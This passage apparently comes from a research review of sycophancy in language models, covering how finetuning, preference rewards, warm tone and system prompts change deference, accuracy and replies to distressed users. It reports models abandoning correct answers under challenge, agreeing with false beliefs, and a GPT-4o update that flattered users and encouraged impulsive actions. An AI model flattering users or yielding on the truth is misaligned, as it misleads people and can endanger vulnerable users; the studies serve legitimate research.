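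Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.70 and the suggested option 0.10. The gap is $\log(0.70/0.10) = 1.95$. A push of 1.83 reduces it to 0.12, so the correct option remains slightly more likely. On another question, the model gives the correct option 0.45 and the suggested one 0.30. The gap is 0.41, so the same push makes the model choose the suggested option. The table is calculated as if the suggestion changes only the score of the option it names.

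| | Correct option | Suggested option | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly held answer, before | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Firmly held answer, after | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Loosely held answer, before | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Loosely held answer, after | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

A test that recorded only changed answers would count the first case as resistance and the second as sycophancy, although the suggestion had the same influence in both. Finetuning makes this a practical problem because the narrower distributions that Jang and colleagues measured come with larger gaps between a model's answer and its closest alternative. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, post-training multiplied the typical gap by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. A larger gap also makes wrong answers harder to change, so a low flip rate can mean that a model is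 harder to correct.

### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models with seven to eight billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions from four datasets and suggested an answer, which they attributed to different people, including the user, a professor, and a stranger who is almost always wrong. For the main analysis, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without a suggestion, then suggested a wrong option.

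The base models were already influenced more by some sources than others, and their finetuned descendants mostly kept the same order. The researchers chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's statement has more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Across the model families and datasets, the base model and its released descendant showed the same direction of difference in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training greatly widened the differences between sources in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left them roughly unchanged in the Llama family.

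Much of the push toward an answer occurs even when no one endorses it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B. In the base models, an unreliable stranger had about as much influence as this mention, and a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to that. The base models therefore defer somewhat to sources, but much of their apparent deference comes from seeing the letter.

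Saying "I think the answer is X" often flipped fewer answers in the finetuned models than in their base models, even though it pushed them toward X no less strongly. From the flip rate alone, one would conclude that finetuning had made these models less sycophantic. Tests on Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters gave similar results. Larger base models did not hold to their answers much more firmly, and the push toward X did not shrink with size.

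### Backing down in conversation

The results were different when the objection came after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to correct answers and sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the gap. The base models dropped almost none of their answers in the firmest fifth and at most 20% in any other fifth, except for Qwen2.5 in its least firm fifth. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. At equal firmness, every finetuned checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base model did.

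Instruction finetuning was enough to increase sycophancy. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint had the highest sycophancy rate, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO to the final model. The researchers excluded OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter, so the comparison with base models covers Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the finetuned models followed it on 12 to 52% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61 to 100%. For most of the models, holding an answer firmly no longer made it less likely to change, and OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighed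 the user's view as evidence should change its loosely held answers more readily than its firm ones. The released Qwen2.5 model did change its loosely held answers more readily, so finetuning doesn't necessarily remove this difference.

### Why the studies disagree about rebuttals

Yang and colleagues find that base models give in to rebuttals more than SFT checkpoints do, while Yao and colleagues find the opposite when the objection comes without an argument. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this conflict, because both studies include Tülu 3 and its base, Llama 3.1. In both studies, Tülu 3 gave in less after DPO than after SFT, so the results conflict only on the step from the base model to SFT.

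The content of the rebuttals probably matters most. SycEval's stronger rebuttals contain arguments and citations, so a model can change its answer by deferring to a claim in the text, which base models already do. A bare objection contains no such claim. The Llama 3.1 base model's behavior provides some support for this explanation. It usually kept its answer after a bare objection but changed about half of its answers when the user named an alternative.

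Firmness also affects the comparison. Base models have smaller gaps, so the same argument will flip more of their answers. Yang and colleagues compare overall rates, which combine differences in firmness with any change in deference. SFT could therefore lower the SycEval score by making answers firmer, even while it teaches the model to back down at a plain objection.

The answer format may contribute too. SycEval uses free-form replies graded by a language model, and base models often go off topic or make up a new question. Yang and colleagues filtered out many such replies, but the grader could have counted any that remained as abandoned answers. Yao and colleagues scored single-letter answers and excluded conversations in which the model didn't give one. This is less ambiguous, but it leaves out longer replies in which a model might defend or reconsider its answer.

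None of these explanations has been tested directly. One could test them by sending SycEval's four kinds of rebuttal separately to the same checkpoints and comparing the results at equal gaps. Other studies do not settle the matter. Yao and colleagues report that Genadi and colleagues (2026) found base models of three to four billion parameters abandoning about half their answers under a bare challenge, whereas Blank and colleagues (2026) found that the tendency to give way grew mainly during preference training.

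### The case for preference training

A small effect in three open models does not show that preference training is harmless elsewhere. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when it increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before preference training, which is normally an SFT checkpoint, and let $r$ be the reward. The ideal result of RLHF is

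$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training does not add new responses in this formula. It changes the weights of responses that the model could already give.

Suppose a share $p$ of the model's responses to a prompt agree with the false belief and the rest correct it. The share of agreeing responses then changes by

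$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing and the correcting responses. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. For weak training, this simply means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Under strong training, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough, even if the average favours correction.

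The reward gap can come from the people who compare responses. In the usual model of these comparisons, the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference in reward. If people prefer the agreeing response 62% of the time, the reward gap is $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5. If a model initially agrees 30% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises this to 41%, and stronger optimisation with $\beta = 4$ raises it to 76%.

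How much sycophancy preference training adds also depends on how often the SFT model already agrees. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises this to 1.6% with $\beta = 1$ and 7% with $\beta = 4$. Under the formula, sycophancy can also decrease, when the reward favours correction. The mixed results of Yang and colleagues are compatible with this, since different datasets can produce reward gaps with different signs.

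Shapira and colleagues report that such gaps are common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training. By design, the penalty would leave in place any sycophancy the model had already learned from SFT.

The best-known commercial case also involves rewards. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

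According to Futurism, OpenAI later said more specifically that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". If OpenAI is right, preference training can both restrain and encourage sycophancy in a single model, depending on the reward. However, this is OpenAI's own diagnosis of a closed model. The model's training also includes SFT on ideal responses written by people, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, and outsiders can't compare the model before and after each stage.

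The two stages are also hard to separate in open models. Much of the SFT data behind SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 comes from stronger models that had already gone through preference training. SFT could therefore pass on sycophancy that another company's model learned from human preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their results show the stage at which these three models became more sycophantic, but not where the sycophancy in the training examples came from.

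### Synthetic examples that separate opinion from truth

If a model has learned to treat a user's opinion as a cue for agreement, training it on examples where the opinion doesn't predict the correct answer should weaken the link. Wei and colleagues made such examples from 17 public datasets. For instance, they turned a labeled film review into the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, or into the false claim that it is negative. They then added the opinion of a fictional professor, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The training response depended only on whether the claim was true.

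They also removed claims that the model got wrong when no opinion was present. If the model can't classify a claim as true or false, the correct responses are effectively random to it, and it can't learn from them to put truth above the user's view. This step was essential for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, which rejected nearly all the false sums when finetuned on the filtered claims but behaved erratically when the filtering was skipped.

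The finetuning took only 1,000 steps, with five parts synthetic data to one part ordinary instruction data. It reduced agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7 to 10.0%, depending on the model, without a clear loss on general benchmarks. On false sums that the user endorsed, the larger models became almost perfectly accurate. But the 8-billion-parameter model began agreeing with every false sum, possibly because it had been guessing whether the claims it trained on were true.

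Sycophancy fell most on inputs that resembled the training examples. Every synthetic prompt used the same template, in which a named academic states a view and the user then asks whether the model agrees. The false sums and the questions about language research have a similar form. The philosophy and politics questions are worded differently, and sycophancy fell less on them. The training data contained no arithmetic, so the improvement did carry over to new subjects, but it carried over less well to new formats.

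Tests with false sums also cannot show whether a model judges claims by their truth or has learned to disagree. Wei and colleagues did not test correct sums, because the models could not reliably recognise them as correct even without a user's opinion. Testing correct sums matters because datasets that teach rebuttal can make a model deny true claims, as Tülu 3 did with real inventions.

### Tuning selected attention heads

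Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tried to correct sycophancy by changing only the attention heads that seemed responsible for it. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the relevant heads, they ran the model on two prompts, one in which the user says "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and one in which the user says "I do think that is true". They copied one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its reply with an apology.

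About 4% of the attention heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling them one after another reduced how often Llama-2-13B-chat apologised from 100% to 18%. Chen and colleagues then finetuned only the 64 most influential heads and froze the rest of the model, a method they call pinpoint tuning. In the training conversations, the model kept correct answers when challenged, but apologised for wrong ones and corrected them.

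The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B-chat. "No apology" is the share of challenges after which the model stood by its answer, and "correct answer kept" is the share of correct first answers that it did not abandon. The results for random heads are averaged over five selections.

| Finetuning | No apology | Correct answer kept | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
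| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | – |
| Low-rank (LoRA) | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |

Pinpoint tuning corrected the behaviour without the loss of mathematical ability that came with full finetuning. Training 64 random heads on the same conversations achieved about 81% of pinpoint tuning's improvement in keeping correct answers, and low-rank finetuning achieved about 90%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the training examples and from limiting how much of the model could change, rather than from the choice of heads.

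These results come from conversations much like the training data, with the same wording for the challenge and mostly the same question sources. Chen and colleagues also tested the model on Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, where no one challenges an earlier answer. There, training the model to keep its answer when challenged reduced agreement with the user's opinion only slightly, from 83.5% to 81.3% with pinpoint tuning and to 80.7% with full finetuning.

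## What a warm tone does to accuracy

Finetuning can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic even when the developer only wants to change its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chat models on friendlier versions of ordinary responses. The warm models made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A later study disputes that warmth is the cause, at least in small models.

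### Rewriting the training responses

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations into six types, such as refusals, factual questions and requests for advice, and drew equally from each. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses.

GPT-4o then rewrote every response. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes the prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" by validating feelings, offering reassurance and using "we" and contractions. The prompt also told it to preserve all facts, leave code and equations alone and add little length. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten responses against the originals.

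They finetuned Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o, all of which had already gone through post-training. To track the change in tone, they used a small language model, GPT-2, to score each reply $y$:

$$\text{warmth}(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{warm context})}{p(y \mid \text{cold context})}$$

A warm context is a phrase like "My friend said", and a cold one is a phrase like "The stranger said". Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found these models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

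### Errors with and without emotion and false beliefs

The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), along with 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

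The researchers then added a sentence to each question that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. For each addition, the table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models'.

| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
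| Relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| – Admiration or deference only | 5.24 |
| Emotion | 8.87 |
| – Sadness only | 11.9 |
| False belief | 11.0 |
| False belief and emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap. The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points.

These averages are smaller than the published figures suggest. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and the press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describes the chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". In the table, only the averages for prompts with sadness or a false belief exceed 10 points.

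False beliefs increased the original models' errors too. The warm models made about 7 points more errors than the originals on plain questions, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a stronger reaction to the user's belief. Even those 4 points may be due to less stable answers rather than more deference. Yao and colleagues' tests distinguish between these two explanations, unlike the tests here.

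### Controls for other causes

A general loss of ability does not explain most of the errors. On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. However, models answer MMLU with the letter of an option and GSM8K with a calculation, while in the main tests they wrote conversational replies like those in the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues do not determine which features of a task lead to the errors.

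Reply length explains little of the difference in errors. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877, and longer replies contained slightly fewer errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

To test whether any finetuning on these conversations would cause the same errors, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on "cold" versions of the responses, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the test conditions. So for these three models, finetuning in general can't explain the warm versions' errors. But the cold rewriting also made the responses more direct, so the two datasets differ in more than warmth.

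The same three models also received the warmth instructions as a system prompt, without finetuning. Accuracy fell less than after finetuning, and less consistently across models and tasks. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

### Finetuning without a change of tone

The cold control leaves out an obvious comparison with a model finetuned on the unrewritten responses. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size and trained three eight-billion-parameter models on unrewritten or warm responses. The table shows how much each score changed after finetuning, in percentage points. MASK, the source of the disinformation questions, here measures whether a model contradicts its own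 beliefs under pressure.

| Model | Responses | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Unrewritten | −9 | −2 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.1 | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 | −8 |
| Qwen3 | Unrewritten | −9 | −5 | −3 | +32 |
| Qwen3 | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 | +34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Unrewritten | −3 | −14 | −10 | −26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 | −11 |

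The warm models did worse than those trained on the original responses in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the mismatch between ShareGPT's long conversations and the single questions in the tests.

This is good evidence for models of this size, but it does not contradict the cold control, which covered only larger models. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, Llama 8B was also the model that lost general knowledge. The tests also differ, because Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leaves little room for a friendly reply to become inaccurate.

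Their results also provide little evidence about sycophancy. They measured it with Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, on which the three original models already agreed with the user 94 to 96% of the time. Warmth training could hardly have raised that rate, and they did not test whether the models agreed with users' false beliefs about facts.

### Competing explanations

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement go together in human writing because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. Training a model to sound warm would then make it more agreeable, much as training on insecure code seems to bring out a broader harmful character. They also suggest that people who compare responses during preference training may have rewarded warmth over correctness, and that finetuning amplifies what the model learned from their choices. Both ideas fit the results,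 but none of the controls tests them directly.

The rewriting could also have weakened corrections in the training data. GPT-4o had to validate feelings and offer comfort without making responses much longer, so it may have replaced some blunt statements with reassurance. The sample of 50 covers only about 1.4% of the responses, so it could have missed such changes. The cold control can't rule this out, because rewriting for directness would tend to sharpen corrections. Accuracy also fell in the system prompt test, which involved no rewritten data, so weakened corrections can't be the whole explanation. They might help explain why finetuning had a larger effect than prompting.

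The choice of conversations may also have contributed. The sorting program counted any response containing "I'm sorry" or "I apologize" as a refusal, which probably included apologies for mistakes. By Shi and colleagues' count, about 8% of ShareGPT conversations are in this category, and equal sampling doubles that share. One example in the preprint seems to reflect such data. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user "You're absolutely right". It then named John Swinney, who was the next leader.

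To separate these explanations, researchers would need to finetune the larger models on the unrewritten responses and give them the same free-text tests. Finetuning on a second version of the warm data, with every softened correction restored, would show how much the rewriting matters.

### Training warmth with less damage

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples, mostly on the same kinds of tasks as their tests. In one version, GPT-4o answered everything warmly. In the other, the answers were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

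Training on the uniformly warm version changed scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by at most three points in any of the three models. A warm tone therefore need not reduce factual accuracy when the examples resemble the tasks. But honesty under pressure, measured by MASK, fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. With the varied tone, it fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and rose by 20 for Qwen3. Both versions used the same prompts, so this difference must come from the responses. It suggests that warmth can reduce honesty when it extends to replies that should contradict the user, although the responses may have differed in content as well as tone.

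With the varied tone, Llama's score on a programming test fell by 11 points, and it still agreed with about 90% of users' opinions. In a single run of RL with a reward for empathy, Qwen2.5 7B became more empathetic and kept its scores on mathematics and TruthfulQA, but lost about six points each on TriviaQA and MASK.

Anthropic reports that after it changed the training data for relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in that area, and less often in other areas too. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tone.

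### The tone of the user's message

Users' prompts also have a tone, and early studies disagreed about how it affects accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the user was very rude and 80.8% when the user was very polite. The test had only 50 base questions, so the difference is two questions.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, repeated the comparison with 1,446 multiple-choice questions on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Rudeness usually lowered accuracy slightly. Of 54 comparisons on individual subjects, four were statistically significant, when two or three would be expected by chance. The largest of these differences was 3.2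 points, between neutral and rude questions about philosophy.

Flattery, like politeness, seems to have little effect on accuracy in English multiple-choice questions. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 88.6% accuracy with sycophantic wording, 88.5% with very polite wording and 88.7% with polite wording. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which covers five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, reports stronger effects that depend on the model, the language and the earlier conversation. So the small effects in English multiple choice may not carry over to longer exchanges.

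Emotional language affects accuracy less consistently than politeness does. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29% on open-ended medical questions, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering, but rose by four points on multiple-choice ones. On factual questions, the models trained on the smaller warm dataset were generally not much more sensitive to emotion than the originals. This differs from Ibrahim and colleagues' result for sadness, but their warm models were trained on different data and answered in free text.

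### Adding "be supportive" to a system prompt

The closest evidence for a developer who adds such an instruction comes from experiments with prompts. Shi and colleagues compared system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the prompts.

| System prompt | GPT-4o mini: TruthfulQA | GPT-4o mini: MedQA | GPT-4o mini: GSM8K | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: MedQA | Llama: GSM8K |
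|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, no emotional language | 82.0 | 75.6 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| "Warm, caring, and supportive" | 82.3 | 75.2 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 39.4 |
| Emotional connection above all | 81.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 39.0 |
| User's closest friend | 80.9 | 73.2 | 84.6 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 64.6 |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 85.3 | 76.6 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 58.6 | 45.3 |

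The plain request for support lowered scores by at most two points on the factual tests and by nearly four on GPT-4o mini's mathematics. The "closest friend" prompt, which Shi and colleagues adapted from Ibrahim and colleagues, lowered Llama's factual accuracy much more but, surprisingly, improved its mathematics. That improvement may have come from the detail in the prompt, as Shi and colleagues suggest, or from the lack of an instruction to be concise.

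The rest of the prompt probably matters as much as the word "supportive". *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes "Be warm, validating and supportive" in one of its prompts for testing sycophancy, alongside instructions to minimise doubt and avoid direct criticism. The accuracy-first prompt allows warmth but forbids the model to agree with wrong claims or hedge correct answers. It gave the best TruthfulQA and MedQA scores in the table for both models, although their replies to counselling questions were less empathetic than with the plain request for support. Sycophancy also remained, with Llama agreeing with the user's opinion 77% of the time and GPT-4o mini 89%.

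A developer can't judge the risk from ordinary benchmark questions alone, because the largest drops in accuracy under Ibrahim and colleagues' warm system prompt came when the user stated a false belief. A better test would ask the same factual questions with and without the warm prompt, and include versions in which the user sounds sad, suggests an answer (right or wrong), or does both.

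## Replies to people in distress

A supportive instruction is riskier when the user is in distress, because a reassuring reply may be the wrong one. For the patient who wants to stop taking antidepressants, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues expect a model instructed to be validating to reply much as its finetuning data does to similar instructions and messages. Some of those replies may come from fixed templates, such as a rule to answer a message about quitting antidepressants with "Thank you for sharing that with me." That sentence is harmless as an opening, but a model that has learned to stop there would not advise the patient to speak to a doctor first.

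### What the review's argument predicts

If the argument is right, the same message should get different replies under different instructions. Replies should also be least reliable for combinations of instruction and message that are rare in the data, even when each part is common. Suppose 1,000 finetuning examples instruct the model to reassure the user, and only ten of them involve a decision that could harm the user. Reassurance is enough in the other 990, so only those ten could teach the model when to add a warning. More examples like those ten should improve the reply to the patient, as contrast examples helped with Tülu 3's denials of real inventions.

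The claim is untested, and it is hard to refute without the finetuning data and a measure of resemblance, since almost any reply resembles something in a large dataset. A model can also respond to a combination it has never seen. Hewitt and colleagues' response-tuned models saw no instructions during finetuning and still answered requests. A validating reply to a dangerous plan could therefore come from pretraining text, in which people often console each other.

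Preference training is another possible source. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that patients or mental health professionals rated the replies used for RLHF. They also warn that a model trained on human ratings may put agreement above truth, and so validate destructive behaviour or avoid confronting a patient.

The main studies of conversations with people in distress test finished models. They can show how changing the prompt or the earlier conversation affects a model's replies, but not which stage of training is responsible for those replies.

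### Too much advice from older models

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared four models with human therapists. The researchers took transcripts of real therapy conversations from public datasets and had the models either write the therapist's next reply or hold a whole conversation with a simulated client. The system prompt, based on prompts people had shared on mental health forums, told each model to act as a professional therapist.

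A GPT-based classifier then sorted the replies into 13 kinds of therapist behaviour, such as reflecting on the client's emotions or solving a problem. For comparison, Chiu and colleagues used 259 conversations in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Experts had already labeled each conversation as high or low quality.

When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4 offered problem-solving 18.1 percentage points more often than average-quality human therapy. The difference was 16.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 14.2 for Llama-2-70B. Across all client messages, the differences were 31.9 points for GPT-4, 23.1 for GPT-3.5 and 19.9 for Llama-2-70B. Low-quality human therapy was less than five points above average-quality therapy, so the models offered problem-solving far more often than even the weaker therapists did.

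All four models reflected on the client's emotions slightly more often than the average therapist, and they mentioned the client's strengths more often than even the high-quality therapists. However, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B offered solutions up to a turn earlier than average, but told clients that their feelings were normal one or two turns later than average. Earlier psychotherapy research suggests that offering solutions before empathy can harm the relationship with the client.

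Chiu and colleagues then changed the system prompt to ask for more questions about the client's experiences, less problem-solving or less normalising. The table shows the percentage of each model's replies that contained the targeted behaviour before and after the change.

| Model | Questions about experiences (aim: more) | Problem-solving (aim: less) | Normalising (aim: less) |
|---|---|---|---|
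| GPT-4 | 29.9 → 57.0 | 47.6 → 26.5 | 21.9 → 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 → 43.9 | 40.1 → 39.2 | 21.9 → 20.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 48.0 → 46.5 | 34.3 → 20.2 | 9.6 → 4.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.1 → 32.3 | 28.0 → 12.4 | 13.7 → 4.7 |

Only GPT-4 changed as intended in all three cases. GPT-3.5 asked more questions but gave almost as much advice as before. The Llama models gave less advice but did not ask more questions. The prompt therefore affects how much advice a model gives, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

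Chiu and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from RLHF, in which people without clinical training reward replies for being immediately helpful. They did not test this, which would require a comparison with base models or SFT checkpoints. The classifier also made many mistakes, with an average F1 score of 58% over the 13 behaviours, compared with 14% for random guessing. The study measured how often a behaviour occurred, but not how skilfully the model carried it out or whether clients got better.

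### Too many questions from newer models

More recent models show almost the opposite tendency. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts therapist turns into ten "moves" by purpose. For example, a question counts as an inquiry if it gathers information, but as a challenge if it tests a rigid belief. "Shared understanding" covers paraphrasing and validating what the client said, and "psychoeducation" means explaining how something works, such as why avoiding a fear keeps it going.

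Five licensed psychologists labeled therapist turns to check the scheme. Their average agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An automatic judge agreed with them about as well, at 0.64, so the researchers used it for the full comparison.

Baldo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra in two ways. In the first, a model read a transcript of a human therapy session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the second, the model led the whole session with a simulated client. They also tried to steer the models by presenting the moves as tools and requiring the model to choose at least one before each reply. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

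| Move | Human therapists | Models in human sessions | With tools | Models leading the session | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

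In the human sessions, the models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists did, often when the client had already said enough to move on. In one session, the client said that a divorce had left them depressed and anxious. The therapist suggested focusing on the depression, but 14 of 16 model replies only asked for more information.

Part of this difference may come from the experiment's design. The system prompt limited the models to two sentences and one purpose per turn, and allowed a turn to be a single question with no introduction. It also prohibited echoing the client's words, which may have discouraged paraphrasing. The judge's instructions count a lone "okay" as shared understanding. Therapists often say this in spoken sessions, but a chatbot has little reason to write it.

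These problems do not explain the effect of the tools, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. In human sessions, the tools removed more than half of the excess questions. The average gap between a model's use of the moves and the therapists' fell from 9.3 to 2.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 4.8 to 2.8 for GLM 5.2, but only from 9.5 to 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Describing the same moves in the system prompt instead only reduced the gaps to 8.1, 4.6 and 9.2 points. Having to choose a move before writing may matter more than having the moves described. When the models led the session, the tools hardly changed how many questions the models asked.

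Baldo and colleagues suggest that the models ask so many questions because of RLHF and training to act as an assistant, whereas Chiu and colleagues thought RLHF was the likely reason GPT-4 asked too few. Both could be right, since the developers may have changed what they reward, but neither group examined the ratings used in RLHF or compared training stages. The studies also differ in their prompts, categories and school of therapy. Most of Baldo and colleagues' transcripts come from cognitive behavioural therapy, which has different aims from motivational interviewing.

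Responding more like a human does not necessarily mean giving better care. Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the digital health company Sword Health, describe the differences without judging which replies are better, and they exclude crises from their analysis.

### Distress that a model treats as a task

A model can also miss the distress altogether. In one failure that Murray and colleagues found with their search tool SURF, a worried parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. Claude Opus 4.5 called the message "an amusing little riddle" and answered that the boy was a donkey.

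In another case, a user had put highly personal comments in a piece of code. Gemini 3 kept to analyzing the code and described the signs of distress as "distracting and unsettling". A third user, writing in Dutch, had severe cancer, a three-year-old son and about €400,000 of debt, and asked which choice about treatment best fitted a list of principles. Gemini worked through the list and concluded that some of the principles were reasons not to treat the cancer. This case is less clear-cut because the user asked for this analysis, but almost any person would have shown some sympathy. Murray and colleagues also show models overlooking suicidal thoughts, and Grok 4.1 mini correcting the grammar of a troubling message instead of responding to its content.

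They call this kind of failure "analytic", meaning that the model focuses on a problem or instruction and neglects the user's other needs. The table shows how many of the 75 final outputs of each search had this fault.

| Model | Analytic failures |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% |
| Gemini 3 | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% |

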